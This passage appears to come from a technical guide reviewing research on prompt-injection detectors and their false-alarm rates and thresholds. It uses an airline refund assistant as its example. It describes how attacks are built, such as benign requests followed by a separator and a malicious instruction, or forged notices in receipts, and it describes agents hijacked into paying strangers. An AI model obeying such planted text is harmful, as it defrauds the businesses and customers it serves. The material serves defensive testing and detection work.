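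The extra training prompts almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts that Shire and Kim had written. On the public prompts, the extra prompts made no difference to DeBERTa-v3, and DistilBERT improved so little that the change could be random variation between training runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference either. If the airline's developers write both the extra training prompts and the test prompts, false alarms may disappear from their test results while customers continue to experience them.

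Changing the threshold does not solve the problem either. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32 percent of the hard prompts a score of at least 0.9, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also miss many attacks. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10 percent of the public prompts.

The form of a prompt had a large effect on whether a classifier flagged it. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59 percent of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as to act as someone or run a script, but only 25 percent of the others. Subject matter also had an effect. In a separate test, the word-count classifier flagged none of the medical texts but 25 percent of the legal ones, which came from European Court of Human Rights cases. DistilBERT caught at least 99 percent of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language, but only 44 percent of those phrased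 in the language of programming.

Shire and Kim chose the hard prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rates don't predict the false-positive rate of a real product. Few airline customers discuss system prompts, but customers often give instructions, so the airline can't assume that its rate will be as low as 1.2 percent.

### Attacks that begin with an ordinary request

An attacker can also make an attack look harmless by borrowing the application's own subject matter. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, built such attacks for assistants in six domains: shares, films, Python programming, travel, Covid and shopping. Each attack has three parts:

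- The framework is an ordinary request in the assistant's domain.
- The separator is a phrase that turns the model away from that request.
- The disruptor is the malicious instruction.

One example is a question about whether loss of smell is a sign of Covid, followed by a suggestion to pause and refocus, and then a request for help with a fake doctor's note.

Kholkar and Ahuja started with questions from public datasets and used GPT-4o to expand them to 100 ordinary requests per domain for each of the training, test and validation sets. They took the separators and malicious instructions from public attack datasets, including HackAPrompt, and had GPT-4o rewrite the separators to avoid familiar trigger phrases. For the benign counterparts, GPT-4o combined an ordinary request with a trigger word from NotInject and a harmless follow-up. In the travel example, someone asks for flights to Los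 Angeles and then for flights without layovers.

The paper reports 1,274 attacks and 339 benign prompts for training, and 641 attacks and 171 benign prompts for testing and validation. The published error rates do not fit 171 benign prompts. InjecGuard's false-positive rate in the travel domain is 99.71 percent, which matches 343 out of 344 but no whole number out of 171. Working back from all the percentages suggests about 641 attacks and between 340 and 357 benign prompts in each domain.

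The next table comes from the paper's first version. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of attacks the detector missed, and the second is the percentage of benign prompts it flagged.

| Detector | Shares | Films | Python | Travel | Covid | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 24 / 49 | 23 / 43 | 31 / 27 | 15 / 82 | 29 / 43 | 24 / 61 |
| InjecGuard | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 | 36 / 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 98 / 100 |
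| PromptGuard | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 24 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| deepset | 0 / 83 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 100 | 1 / 17 | 0 / 80 | 1 / 62 |
| Fmops | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | 16 / 6 | 7 / 9 | 14 / 3 | 7 / 5 | 9 / 13 | 16 / 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70 / 20 | 76 / 25 | 58 / 63 | 64 / 21 | 70 / 30 | 64 / 25 |
| CaptureGuard | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | – | – | – |

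PromptGuard, an earlier version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, caught every attack. But in five domains it also flagged nearly every benign prompt, so its perfect recall there is worthless. It distinguished attacks from benign prompts only in the Python domain.

Fmops flagged nothing. This is hard to reconcile with Li and Liu's results, in which it flagged more than 40 percent of NotInject, because CAPTURE's benign prompts use the same trigger words. The evaluation code may have misread the detector's output.

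In five domains, InjecGuard labelled nearly every attack benign and nearly every benign prompt an attack. A detector that flagged 30 percent of prompts at random would miss 70 percent of attacks and flag 30 percent of benign prompts, so its two error rates would add up to 100 percent. InjecGuard's add up to almost 200 percent, so it must have separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly but given each the wrong label.

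Swapped labels in the evaluation code would produce exactly this pattern. If the labels were swapped, InjecGuard would be the best of the existing detectors in those five domains. Kholkar and Ahuja discuss its missed attacks and false alarms as two separate weaknesses. Until someone reruns the detector to check, its results for those domains are not evidence that it fails on attacks written for a domain.

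GPT-4o had the best balance of errors among the existing detectors, though it may have had an advantage because it also generated much of the data. There is no obvious reason to doubt ProtectAI v2's results, which are discouraging for an airline. The detector missed 15 percent of the travel attacks and flagged 82 percent of the benign travel prompts.

Kholkar and Ahuja trained three detectors, one each for shares, films and Python, and called them CaptureGuard. The detectors had near-zero error rates on test data made by the same pipeline as their training data, with the same generating model and list of trigger words. Shire and Kim's experiment shows that such a result may be a poor guide to performance on text from elsewhere. On outside benchmarks, CaptureGuard's accuracy was 81 percent on NotInject, 75 percent on WildGuard and 66 percent on BIPIA, roughly the same as InjecGuard's. NotInject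 was not fully independent, since the trigger words for the training data came from it.

CAPTURE's attacks are also only partly targeted. The opening request fits the application, but the malicious instructions come from generic datasets. All are direct attacks that consist of a single message, and none resembles a forged receipt that asks for a refund.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, made benign counterparts by changing each attack as little as possible. They studied linear probes that read an agent's activations after each tool output, much like Fomin's probes for prompts. A developer can use such a probe as a fast first filter and send whatever it flags to a slower second check, such as another language model. Kale and Vishwanath tested six open-weight models on AgentDojo's four applications,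 which simulate a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel agency.

Researchers usually train and test these probes on runs that contain an attack. They label the moment right after the agent reads the injected text as positive and the other moments as negative. In AgentDojo, however, injections arrive at predictable points and usually make the tool output longer.

Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing lengths of text. It used neither the words nor the activations, but its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the standard probes. Like the dataset shortcuts that Fomin found, these cues can produce a high score without the classifier being able to recognise an injection. Testing on applications left out of training did not expose this problem, because they contained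 the same cues.

They then created stricter comparisons. In one of their tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker has planted a request in the bill for a transfer to a different account. They varied the planted text as follows:

- A clean twin is the same moment of the same task with no planted text.
- A harmless look-alike has the formatting of the attack but contains an innocent notice, such as that a meeting has moved.
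- A harmless instruction is a plain sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- A plain-text attack is the attacker's request without its formatting.

For four models, 85 to 89 percent of the attacked conversations reconstructed from clean runs matched the real ones token for token. So in most pairs, the attacked conversation and its clean counterpart differ only in the planted text.

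They added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as matched negatives. They also added the rest of the clean runs and some plain-text attacks. No probe was trained on harmless instructions. For each kind of test case, the table shows the percentage that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5, taking the median across the six models.

| Applications | Probe | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
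|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Standard probe | 80 | 98 | 90 | 98 |
| Familiar | New classifier, standard data | 59 | 95 | 81 | 97 |
| Familiar | New classifier, matched negatives | 17 | 11 | 33 | 96 |
| New | Standard probe | 70 | 94 | 82 | 95 |
| New | New classifier, standard data | 39 | 81 | 58 | 89 |
| New | New classifier, matched negatives | 6 | 10 | 15 | 58 |

In familiar applications, the standard probe flagged 80 percent of harmless twins and 98 percent of look-alikes. With matched negatives and a different classifier, those shares fell to 17 and 11 percent. Changing the classifier alone reduced the share of flagged twins to 59 percent, while the improvement on look-alikes came almost entirely from the matched negatives.

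Adding each kind of matched negative mainly reduced false alarms on that kind. In a separate comparison, adding only twins lowered the share of twins that the probe flagged from 57 to 22 percent, but it still flagged 89 percent of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes lowered the share of flagged look-alikes from 96 to 12 percent, but the probe still flagged 37 percent of twins. When Kale and Vishwanath added the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation, the probe still flagged 45 percent of twins. Adding more benign traffic seems to help much less than adding benign traffic from the moments when attacks arrive.

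The correction also generalized poorly to other formatting. In familiar applications, the new probe flagged 49 percent of harmless notices placed in two other attack templates, compared with 11 percent in the template it had trained on. A developer who makes look-alikes for one style of attack should expect false alarms on harmless text that resembles other styles.

An airline that rents a commercial model can't read the model's activations, but it can use matched negatives to train a filter that needs only text. Kale and Vishwanath tried this with a classifier that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In familiar applications, training on matched negatives reduced the classifier's false alarm rate on harmless look-alikes from 81 percent to 4 percent.

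In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probe with matched negatives flagged only 58 percent of plain-text attacks, compared with 95 percent for the standard probe. Look-alikes seem to cause most of the loss, because adding them alone lowered the share flagged from 87 to 60 percent. The probe with matched negatives still ranked plain-text attacks above their twins better than the standard probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. Its scores were lower overall, so the number of attacks it flags depends heavily on the threshold.

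If the detector came from a vendor that had never seen the airline's data, an attack on the airline written in ordinary prose would be close to this case. The detector might then miss the attack even if it had a low false-alarm rate on the airline's traffic.

The results for familiar applications may be somewhat inflated. AgentDojo uses the same attacker account or address throughout an application, so a probe could partly learn to recognise that string. All the runs also come from one benchmark and one system prompt, and no attacker adapted to the probe.

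### Matched pairs for the airline

The airline could build similar sets from its own cases. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to reimburse her hotel after a cancelled flight and attaches the receipt. The airline's testers can keep her request, her booking and the receipt fixed, and change one line of the receipt:

| Version | The changed line | Should the detector flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Formatted attack | A notice in the style of the airline's back office tells the assistant to refund the flight to a stranger's account | Yes |
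| Plain-text attack | An ordinary sentence makes the same request | Yes |
| Clean twin | No added line | No |
| Look-alike | A notice in the back-office style says that the hotel's reception has moved | No |
| Harmless instruction | The hotel asks guests to return their key cards | No |
| Shared vocabulary | The hotel says that it has refunded a minibar charge to the guest's account | No |

The airline needs the last version, which is not one of Kale and Vishwanath's cases, because any attack on the refund tool is likely to mention refunds and accounts. A detector could come to treat those words as signs of an attack, as other detectors do with "ignore".

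The attacks and the benign versions should both contain many different account numbers, so that no number identifies an attack. All versions of one receipt should go in the same set, either training or test, because near-copies in both would inflate the score. The harmless lines should come from real receipts where possible, because Shire and Kim's invented prompts helped little with text from other sources.

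Averages can hide a failure to tell the six versions of a receipt apart, so the airline should also count the receipts for which the detector classifies every version correctly. For a detector that flags everything, recall is perfect but this count is zero.

Direct attacks also need to be paired with similar legitimate requests. One customer might tell the assistant to ignore her last message and cancel her flight, while another might tell it to ignore the fare rules and refund a nonrefundable ticket. Both messages contain "ignore", but only the second is an attack, because customers may withdraw their own instructions but not override the airline's. To label these messages correctly, a detector needs information about who gave each instruction.

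### When the text is the same

Some pairs have identical text. In Kale and Vishwanath's example, the genuine bill also contains a request for a bank transfer. The agent should make the transfer because the user has asked it to pay the bill. If the user had asked only for a summary of the same bill, an agent that paid it would have gone beyond its task.

The same is true of the sentence that asks the airline's assistant to refund a booking to a certain account:

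| Where the sentence appears | What the customer asked for | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| In the account holder's own message | That refund | Apply the fare rules and proceed |
| In a hotel receipt | Reimbursement for the hotel | Ignore the sentence |
| In a letter that the account holder wrote and attached | For the assistant to act on her letter | Apply the fare rules and proceed |
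| In an email that the account holder pasted into the chat | An opinion on whether the email is a fraud | Discuss the sentence without acting on it |

The detectors in PIDS-Bench take one piece of text as input and keep no memory of the conversation, so they couldn't tell these four cases apart. Better training data can't remove this limit, but a detector with access to more of the application can do better.

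Knowing who wrote the text can help distinguish an attack from an ordinary request. The application can label each passage for the detector as coming from a customer's message, an attachment or the output of a tool. The source does not always identify the author, as the letter and the pasted email show. A thief who has taken over a customer's account also writes in the customer's chat.

Another signal is what the user asked for. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested, so their labels already depend on the user's request. This signal works best when the request is narrow. A customer who asks for one hotel bill to be reimbursed has not asked for a refund to a new account. But if she tells the assistant to deal with everything in her inbox, it is much harder to tell which instructions in her emails fall outside the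 request.

The detector can also look at what the agent does or is about to do, such as sending a refund to a stranger. That refund is harmful even if the text that led to it looked innocent, while a planted sentence does no harm if the agent ignores it.

### Judging the agent's actions

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes several defences that work this way. MELON compares the agent's next action with the action it would take without the user's task. If the agent would make the same tool call either way, something in the data probably caused it. AttriGuard reruns the agent with weakened versions of what it has read to check whether untrusted text caused a tool call. Both defences require control of the running agent.

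DriftNet itself takes only two inputs, a log of the agent's steps and a list of the user's known contacts. For each step, the log records which tool the agent called, its stated reason, the details it supplied and what the tool returned. DriftNet turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds four numbers that describe whether the step involved an email address or web address not already known to the user. A small neural network then processes the whole sequence.

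The network classifies each run as hijacked by an attacker or not, and labels every step as benign, as the point where an injection arrived, as hijacked, or as an injection the agent resisted. In one example, an agent looks up the fees for a loan, and the tool's answer contains a supposed policy that requires sending sensitive information to an outside address. All four added numbers are zero at that step because the agent has done nothing wrong. Three of them rise above zero at the next step, when the agent adds the outside address as a beneficiary.

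Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained and tested DriftNet on AgentDrift, their own benchmark of 12,536 simulated runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They tested it on tasks that did not appear in training. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on surface features such as suspicious keywords, the number of steps and the number of outside recipients.

| Kind of run | Test runs | Flagged by surface features | Flagged by DriftNet |
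|---|---|---|---|
| Agent followed an injection | 775 | 57.9% | 98.5% |
| Agent read an injection but resisted | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Harmless content that resembled an attack | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |

The surface classifier did worst when only a small part of a run went wrong. When the agent obeyed the injection for a step or two and then recovered, the classifier caught 11 percent of runs and DriftNet caught 99 percent. When the agent acted on the injection only after several normal steps, the classifier caught 17 percent and DriftNet caught 93 percent.

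These high scores should be treated with caution because the data are simulated. One language model generated every run, and each run is set in an invented world with its own user, company and contacts. Whether the agent had been hijacked could be predicted with 86.9 percent accuracy from the run's world alone, compared with 55.0 percent for always giving the most common answer. DriftNet processes the names and addresses in the log, so it could partly rely on this pattern. Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out that the pattern can't explain how DriftNet found the exact right step in 98.7 percent of hijacked runs.

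The log also contains the agent's stated reasons, so resisted attacks may be easy to recognise if the agent writes that it is ignoring an instruction. Nobody has yet tested DriftNet on logs from a real product or against attackers who know how it works.

DriftNet reads a completed log, so it could help the airline's staff trace a fraudulent refund but not stop one. To prevent the payment, the airline would have to run a similar check after the assistant chooses the refund tool and before the tool runs. The application can then compare the refund account with the one on the booking. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because customers do change banks, but it is a good reason to ask the account holder to confirm.

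Some attacks produce no unusual action to detect. DriftNet missed 12 hijacked runs, and in 11 of them the agent acted only within the user's own systems, such as by freezing a card or moving an email to a folder. In 9 of the 12, the step where the injection supposedly arrived contained no readable instruction, so faulty data probably explains part of the failure. But the airline could still have this problem with queue-jumping complaints, because the assistant would call the same tool with the same kind of input as for a genuinely urgent complaint.

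## Setting a detector's threshold on the application's own traffic

A detector gives each item a score, and the airline chooses the score at which the application blocks the item or sends it for a second check. Nearly all of the airline's traffic is benign, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than correct ones. Security researchers call this the base-rate problem.

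### How many alarms are real

Suppose that attacks make up a share π of an application's N items, and that the detector has recall r and false-positive rate f at the chosen threshold. It then flags rπN attacks and f(1 − π)N benign items. Dividing the flagged attacks by all the flagged items gives the share of alarms that are real:

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

For one million items, a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the results are:

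| Share of attacks | Attacks | Attacks flagged | Benign items flagged | All alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 480,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 | 0.9% |

The airline doesn't know which row describes its own traffic. Kale and Vishwanath note that an attack rate of 1 percent is close to an estimate for CVs sent to employers but higher than the estimates for web pages. If one item in 10,000 is an attack, the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.0095 percent, or one benign item in 10,500, for half of the alarms to be real.

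A balanced public test set can measure recall and the false-positive rate, because neither depends on the mix of attacks and benign items. The share of alarms that are real does depend on that mix. It is 99 percent in such a test, which gives a developer no reason to expect that 99 percent of the alarms in production could be false. Many test sets are also too small to measure the low false-positive rates that matter. With 500 benign items, the lowest rate above zero that a test can measure is 0.2 percent.

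AUROC doesn't answer the question either. It compares attacks with benign items in pairs, so it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. The detector with the higher AUROC can also perform worse at the few thresholds the airline can use.

### Recall at very low false-positive rates

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark and a detector designed with the base-rate problem in mind. It divides requests to a language model into two kinds. Conversational data consists of questions typed into a general chatbot, with no developer's prompt. Application-structured data combines a developer's prompt, such as an instruction to summarise a passage, with the text to be processed.

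They count all conversational data as benign, because a chatbot user has no application to subvert and is unlikely to attack herself. This suits a company that offers one model to both chatbot users and developers and needs a detector that doesn't interfere with ordinary chat. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the airline's customer messages, even if they read like chat, because the assistant has fare rules that a customer can try to override.

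Jacob and colleagues trained their detector on 20,000 examples and tested it on about 24,000 from other datasets. The table gives recall in percent at four false-positive rates:

| Detector | AUROC | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4 | 16.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
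| PromptShield (DeBERTa) | 0.976 | 43.2 | 40.5 | 31.5 | 0.0 |
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.998 | 94.8 | 87.8 | 65.3 | 47.5 |

PromptGuard has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Even the best detector, with an almost perfect AUROC, misses more than half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent. In the example with 100 attacks among a million items, lowering this detector's false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.05 percent would cut the alarms from about 10,100 to about 550, of which about one in eleven would be real. It would also reduce the attacks caught from 95 to 48.

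A vendor's default threshold may be far from a usable one. At a threshold of 0.5, PromptGuard flagged 2.9 percent of the benign items and caught 22.8 percent of the attacks. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to lower the false-positive rate to about 1 percent. Meta had reported 71 percent recall at that false-positive rate on its own test data, more than five times the recall Jacob and colleagues measured.

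The figures for the new detector are probably too favourable. Jacob and colleagues chose each threshold using the test data, and say they should have used separate validation data. The lowest rates are also based on very few texts, since 0.05 percent would be only 12 even if all 24,000 test items had been benign. The training and test attacks share four constructions, though with different linking phrases, so the results don't show how the detector would handle an attack written for the airline.

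One of their experiments supports building a detector for a single application. When they left conversational data out of the training set, recall on application-structured data rose from 53.7 to 70.9 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 0.32 percent of chatbot requests, up from 0.06 percent when conversational data was included in training. A model provider might reject that trade-off, but the extra flags would not affect an airline that runs no general chatbot.

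### How rankings change with the test

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* compared several kinds of detector on three unfamiliar test sets. It trained most of them on 694 prompts, repeating the training with three different samples from the same pool. It used ProtectAI v2 as released. It ranked the detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign prompts, and separately by recall at low false-positive rates. Some detectors include structural features, hand-written rules that check for signs such as forged system messages.

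| Test set | Best by macro-F1 | Its recall at 5% false positives | A detector with higher recall | Its recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks, everyday instructions | DeBERTa | 52% | RoBERTa with structural features | 59% |
| Injections, NotInject's benign prompts | Word counts | 54% | DeBERTa | 60% |
| Qualifire | Sentence embeddings with structural features | 24% | RoBERTa with structural features | 31% |

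The detector with the best macro-F1 was different on each set, and on every set another detector caught more attacks at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The NotInject row is the weakest evidence, because DeBERTa's recall there had a standard deviation of 37 points over three training runs. The training set was also small, so the results provide little evidence about which type of detector is best in general.

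The reversals can be large. Adding indicators of typical attack wording to the word-count detector improved its macro-F1 on the HarmBench set from 0.50 to 0.56. On the set with NotInject's prompts, where the benign texts use the same wording, the indicators reduced recall from 54 percent to 5 percent at a 5 percent false-positive rate. ProtectAI v2 caught 0.3 percent of the attacks in that set at the same false-positive rate, but it had the highest recall of the compared detectors on Qualifire. A developer who tested on only one of these sets could easily choose a detector that performs poorly on another.

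### When moving the threshold doesn't help

If a detector ranks attacks above benign items but its threshold is in the wrong place, a new threshold will help. No threshold will help if its scores don't separate the two. Biswas found both problems in tests on BIPIA documents with planted instructions that changed the model's behaviour. The thresholds in those tests flagged 1 percent of deepset's benign prompts.

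Biswas used a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as one detector by asking it whether each text contained an injection. Its AUROC on these documents was 0.91, but it missed 80.5 percent of the attacks while flagging only 0.1 percent of the benign documents. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks with few false alarms.

ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.42 on the same documents, which is worse than guessing, and flagged 39.7 percent of the benign ones. Biswas then reset its threshold to flag only 1 percent of BIPIA's own benign documents, which raised the share of missed attacks from 69.3 to 99.3 percent. Resetting the larger Prompt Guard 2 the same way raised its share from 69.3 to 96.0 percent. If the airline saw such a result on its own traffic, it would need another detector.

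Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack, by averaging 1 − p over all the missed attacks, where p is the score that the detector gave the attack. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and kind of attack with enough misses to measure. Biswas concedes that low thresholds explain part of this result. The three released detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, and a missed attack by definition scores below the threshold, so their averages could not have been lower than 0.972. However, the missed attacks scored only 0.001 to 0.007 on average, well below most of the thresholds. A rule that sends only items with uncertain scores to a person would therefore let most of the missed attacks through.

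Calibration error, the usual check on a detector's confidence, would not have revealed the problem. It compares scores with outcomes, and in a well-calibrated detector about 30 percent of the items that score 0.3 are attacks. On documents with planted scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a low calibration error of 0.062 over all items but 0.907 over the attacks alone. The two figures differ because attacks were a small share of the items, and m confidently missed attacks among N items can add at most m/N to the overall error. In the example with 100 attacks among a million items, missing every attack would add at most 0.0001.

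### Curated prompts and real users

*Beyond AUROC* tested whether thresholds set on curated prompts keep their false-positive rate on messages from real users. It tested four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals and one that measures how unusual the text is, each with four open chat models. It set the thresholds using 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training models, with the aim of flagging 5 percent of benign prompts. The test prompts came from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of messages people had sent to chatbots.

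With these thresholds, the MTK detector flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of ToxicChat's benign prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5 percent. With a sample of 200, chance alone could push the rate up to about 9 percent, but most combinations were above that too.

Setting MTK's thresholds on other ToxicChat prompts reduced its false-positive rate to between 3.2 and 5.4 percent. On Llama-2, this also reduced its average recall across twelve jailbreak families from 96.5 to 57.0 percent. Much of the earlier recall had therefore depended on flagging too many ordinary prompts. When the target false-positive rate was 1 percent, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6 percent recall on any model, although their average AUROCs reached 0.962.

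A small change in the threshold can determine whether a detector catches nearly all or nearly none of one kind of attack. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4 percent of a family of jailbreaks that add a suffix to a harmful request at a false-positive rate of 5.4 percent, and all of them at 7.6 percent. Its AUROC for this family was 0.942. The airline should therefore check recall separately for each kind of attack, because average recall can be high even when the detector misses almost every attack of one kind.

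The airline probably uses different detectors and chat models from those in this study, and jailbreaks differ from injections. But the effect on false alarms comes from the benign prompts, so an injection detector could have the same problem if its vendor set the threshold on tidy examples. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly.

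### Three thresholds on simulated applications

Kale and Vishwanath tested probes on AgentDojo at three thresholds. The first was the default, 0.5. They set the second to flag 1 percent of the normal tool outputs in the applications used for training, and the third to flag 1 percent of the normal tool outputs in the tested application. They set the third threshold using half of the application's user tasks and measured the results on the other half.

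The table shows medians over six models. "Stopped" is the share of successful attacks (those the agent followed) that the probe flagged, assuming the second check catches every attack sent to it. "Checks" is the number of second checks per million tool outputs if 1 percent of those outputs contain an attack.

| Applications | Threshold | Standard probe: stopped | Standard probe: checks | With matched negatives: stopped | With matched negatives: checks |
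|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Default | 100% | 315,000 | 99% | 74,000 |
| Familiar | Set on training applications | 79% | 20,000 | 95% | 21,000 |
| Familiar | Set on tested application | 86% | 18,000 | 94% | 31,000 |
| New | Default | 100% | 290,000 | 88% | 41,000 |
| New | Set on training applications | 80% | 60,000 | 82% | 37,000 |
| New | Set on tested application | 87% | 23,000 | 74% | 21,000 |

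At the default threshold, the standard probe sends almost a third of tool outputs in familiar applications to the second check. If each check takes one second, a million outputs require about 88 hours of checking.

In new applications, setting the threshold on the tested application's own traffic reduced the number of checks for both probes. The standard probe also stopped more attacks, but the probe with matched negatives stopped fewer. A developer can use an application's own benign traffic to estimate how many false alarms to expect, but not to predict how attacks will score.

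Which probe looked better in new applications also depended on the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath explain that a threshold strict enough to flag only 1 percent of normal outputs is higher than the scores of most harmless twins, so it hides most of the standard probe's tendency to react to the moment in the conversation.

The airline's own traffic could matter more if the airline rents a commercial model and has to use a filter that reads only text. Kale and Vishwanath's word-count filter with matched negatives stopped 38 percent of successful attacks in new applications when its threshold came from the training applications, and 87 percent when the threshold was set on the new application's traffic.

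These results have wide margins of error, since each model had only 48 to 163 successful attacks in familiar applications and 111 to 318 in new ones. Even a threshold set on the right application can miss its target. For the model Gemma-4-31B in familiar applications, the threshold for the probe with matched negatives was set to flag 1 percent of normal outputs, but the probe flagged 16 percent of those from the other half of the user tasks.

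Real traffic may also contain more instructions than AgentDojo's, including harmless ones meant for human readers, such as a hotel's request to return a key card. Kale and Vishwanath estimated that if a quarter of normal outputs in new applications contained such an instruction, the number of checks at the tested application's threshold would rise from 23,000 to 54,000 for the standard probe and from 21,000 to 33,000 for the probe with matched negatives.

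None of these five studies used labelled production traffic from a single application. ToxicChat and WildChat come closest because real people wrote the prompts, but those people were writing to general chatbots. AgentDojo has an application's tools and data but no real customers. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, so at least one company handles the kind of traffic such a study would need.

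### A procedure for the airline

The airline can set and check its own threshold in seven steps:

1. Decide how many false alarms the staff or the second check can handle. If the assistant processes 50,000 items a day and the staff can review 50 false alarms, the target false-positive rate is 0.1 percent.
2. Score a random sample of several weeks' traffic, keeping customer messages, attachments and tool outputs separate.
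3. Look for attacks in the sample and remove the confirmed ones.
4. Take the earlier weeks and find the threshold that flags the target share of each type of item.
5. Keep that threshold and measure the false-positive rate on the later weeks.
6. Run test attacks through the detector at the same threshold, and record the recall for each kind of attack.
7. Repeat the procedure when the product, its customers or the detector changes.

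Each type of item needs its own threshold because a detector may score receipts higher than chat messages. With a single threshold, receipts could cause nearly all of the false alarms. Splitting the sample by date is better than splitting it at random, since a random split puts the same customers and standard emails in both parts. If the false-alarm rate in the later weeks is far above the target, the airline can raise the threshold, but it needs new traffic to test the new threshold. Otherwise, it would be choosing the threshold on its test data, as Jacob and colleagues did.

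Estimating a low false-positive rate takes a large sample. If the detector flags 10 of 10,000 benign items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.18 percent. If it flags none of 3,000, the airline can only conclude that the rate is probably below 0.1 percent. Both calculations assume the items are independent, so a thousand copies of the same newsletter count for little more than one.

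A product change can suddenly make a threshold obsolete, as when Slack AI began to read uploaded documents. Adding a refund tool or a new language could do the same for the airline.

Updating the detector can also change which attacks it catches, even if the airline resets the threshold. MTK uses 800 malicious examples for comparison, and *Beyond AUROC* replaced 200 of them with examples resembling the suffix attacks. On Llama-3, recall on those attacks rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. So the airline also has to repeat the test attacks after an update.

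### Hidden attacks and private data

The airline can't assume that its sample is free of attacks. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sampled items are attacks and that they have the highest scores. If the target false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, a threshold that flags the top ten items would catch ten attacks and miss the other 90. A single attack in the sample would hardly change the threshold, but an attacker who knew about the sampling could send many obvious attacks to push it up.

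Reviewers can prevent most of this by reading the items with the highest scores, because only those affect the threshold. They should remove an item only if it is an attack under the airline's own rules. If they also remove benign messages that look odd, the threshold will be too low and similar messages will cause false alarms later.

Reading the highest-scoring items won't find attacks like the ones in Biswas's study, which scored close to zero. To look for those, the airline can review a random sample of low-scoring items and compare them with its records of disputed refunds. If attacks are as rare as one in 10,000, a sample of a few hundred will probably contain none, so the refund records may be more useful.

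Customers' messages contain names, card numbers and sometimes medical reasons for cancelling a trip. Setting a threshold requires only the scores, so the application can score items where they are already stored and keep no extra copy of most of them. People need to read only the items under review, and the airline can restrict who sees them and delete its copies afterwards. If it wants to replace names and numbers with invented ones, it should score the items first, because the replacements could change the scores. Once the airline deletes the text, it can't score it again, so it will need a fresh sample each time it changes detectors.

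## What a red-team test of one application should cover

Even a detector with a well-chosen threshold lets some attacks through. The damage they do depends on the assistant's tools, permissions and rules, none of which appear in a list of prompts. Red-teamers should therefore start from the application and work out what an attacker could gain from it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between testing a language model, where testers should look for a prompt that produces harmful text, and testing an agent, where they should look for a sequence of inputs that produces a harmful action. An agent that answers politely while sending private data to a stranger would pass the first test but fail the second.

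### From the application to forbidden outcomes

Suppose the airline has extended its assistant, which can now also cancel bookings, rank complaints by urgency and save notes about a customer for later conversations. The testers can begin with five lists:

1. What is worth protecting: the airline's money, passengers' personal data, the bookings themselves, and the order in which staff handle complaints.
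2. What the assistant can do: look up and cancel bookings, pay refunds, save notes, rank complaints and reply to customers.
3. Where untrusted text comes in: chat messages, attachments, free-text fields in booking records, and saved notes.
4. Who uses the assistant and what each person may do: an account holder may claim a refund, for example, while a fellow passenger may see the flight times but not the payment details.
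5. Which rules must always hold: for example, a refund goes to the account that paid, unless the account holder has confirmed another one.

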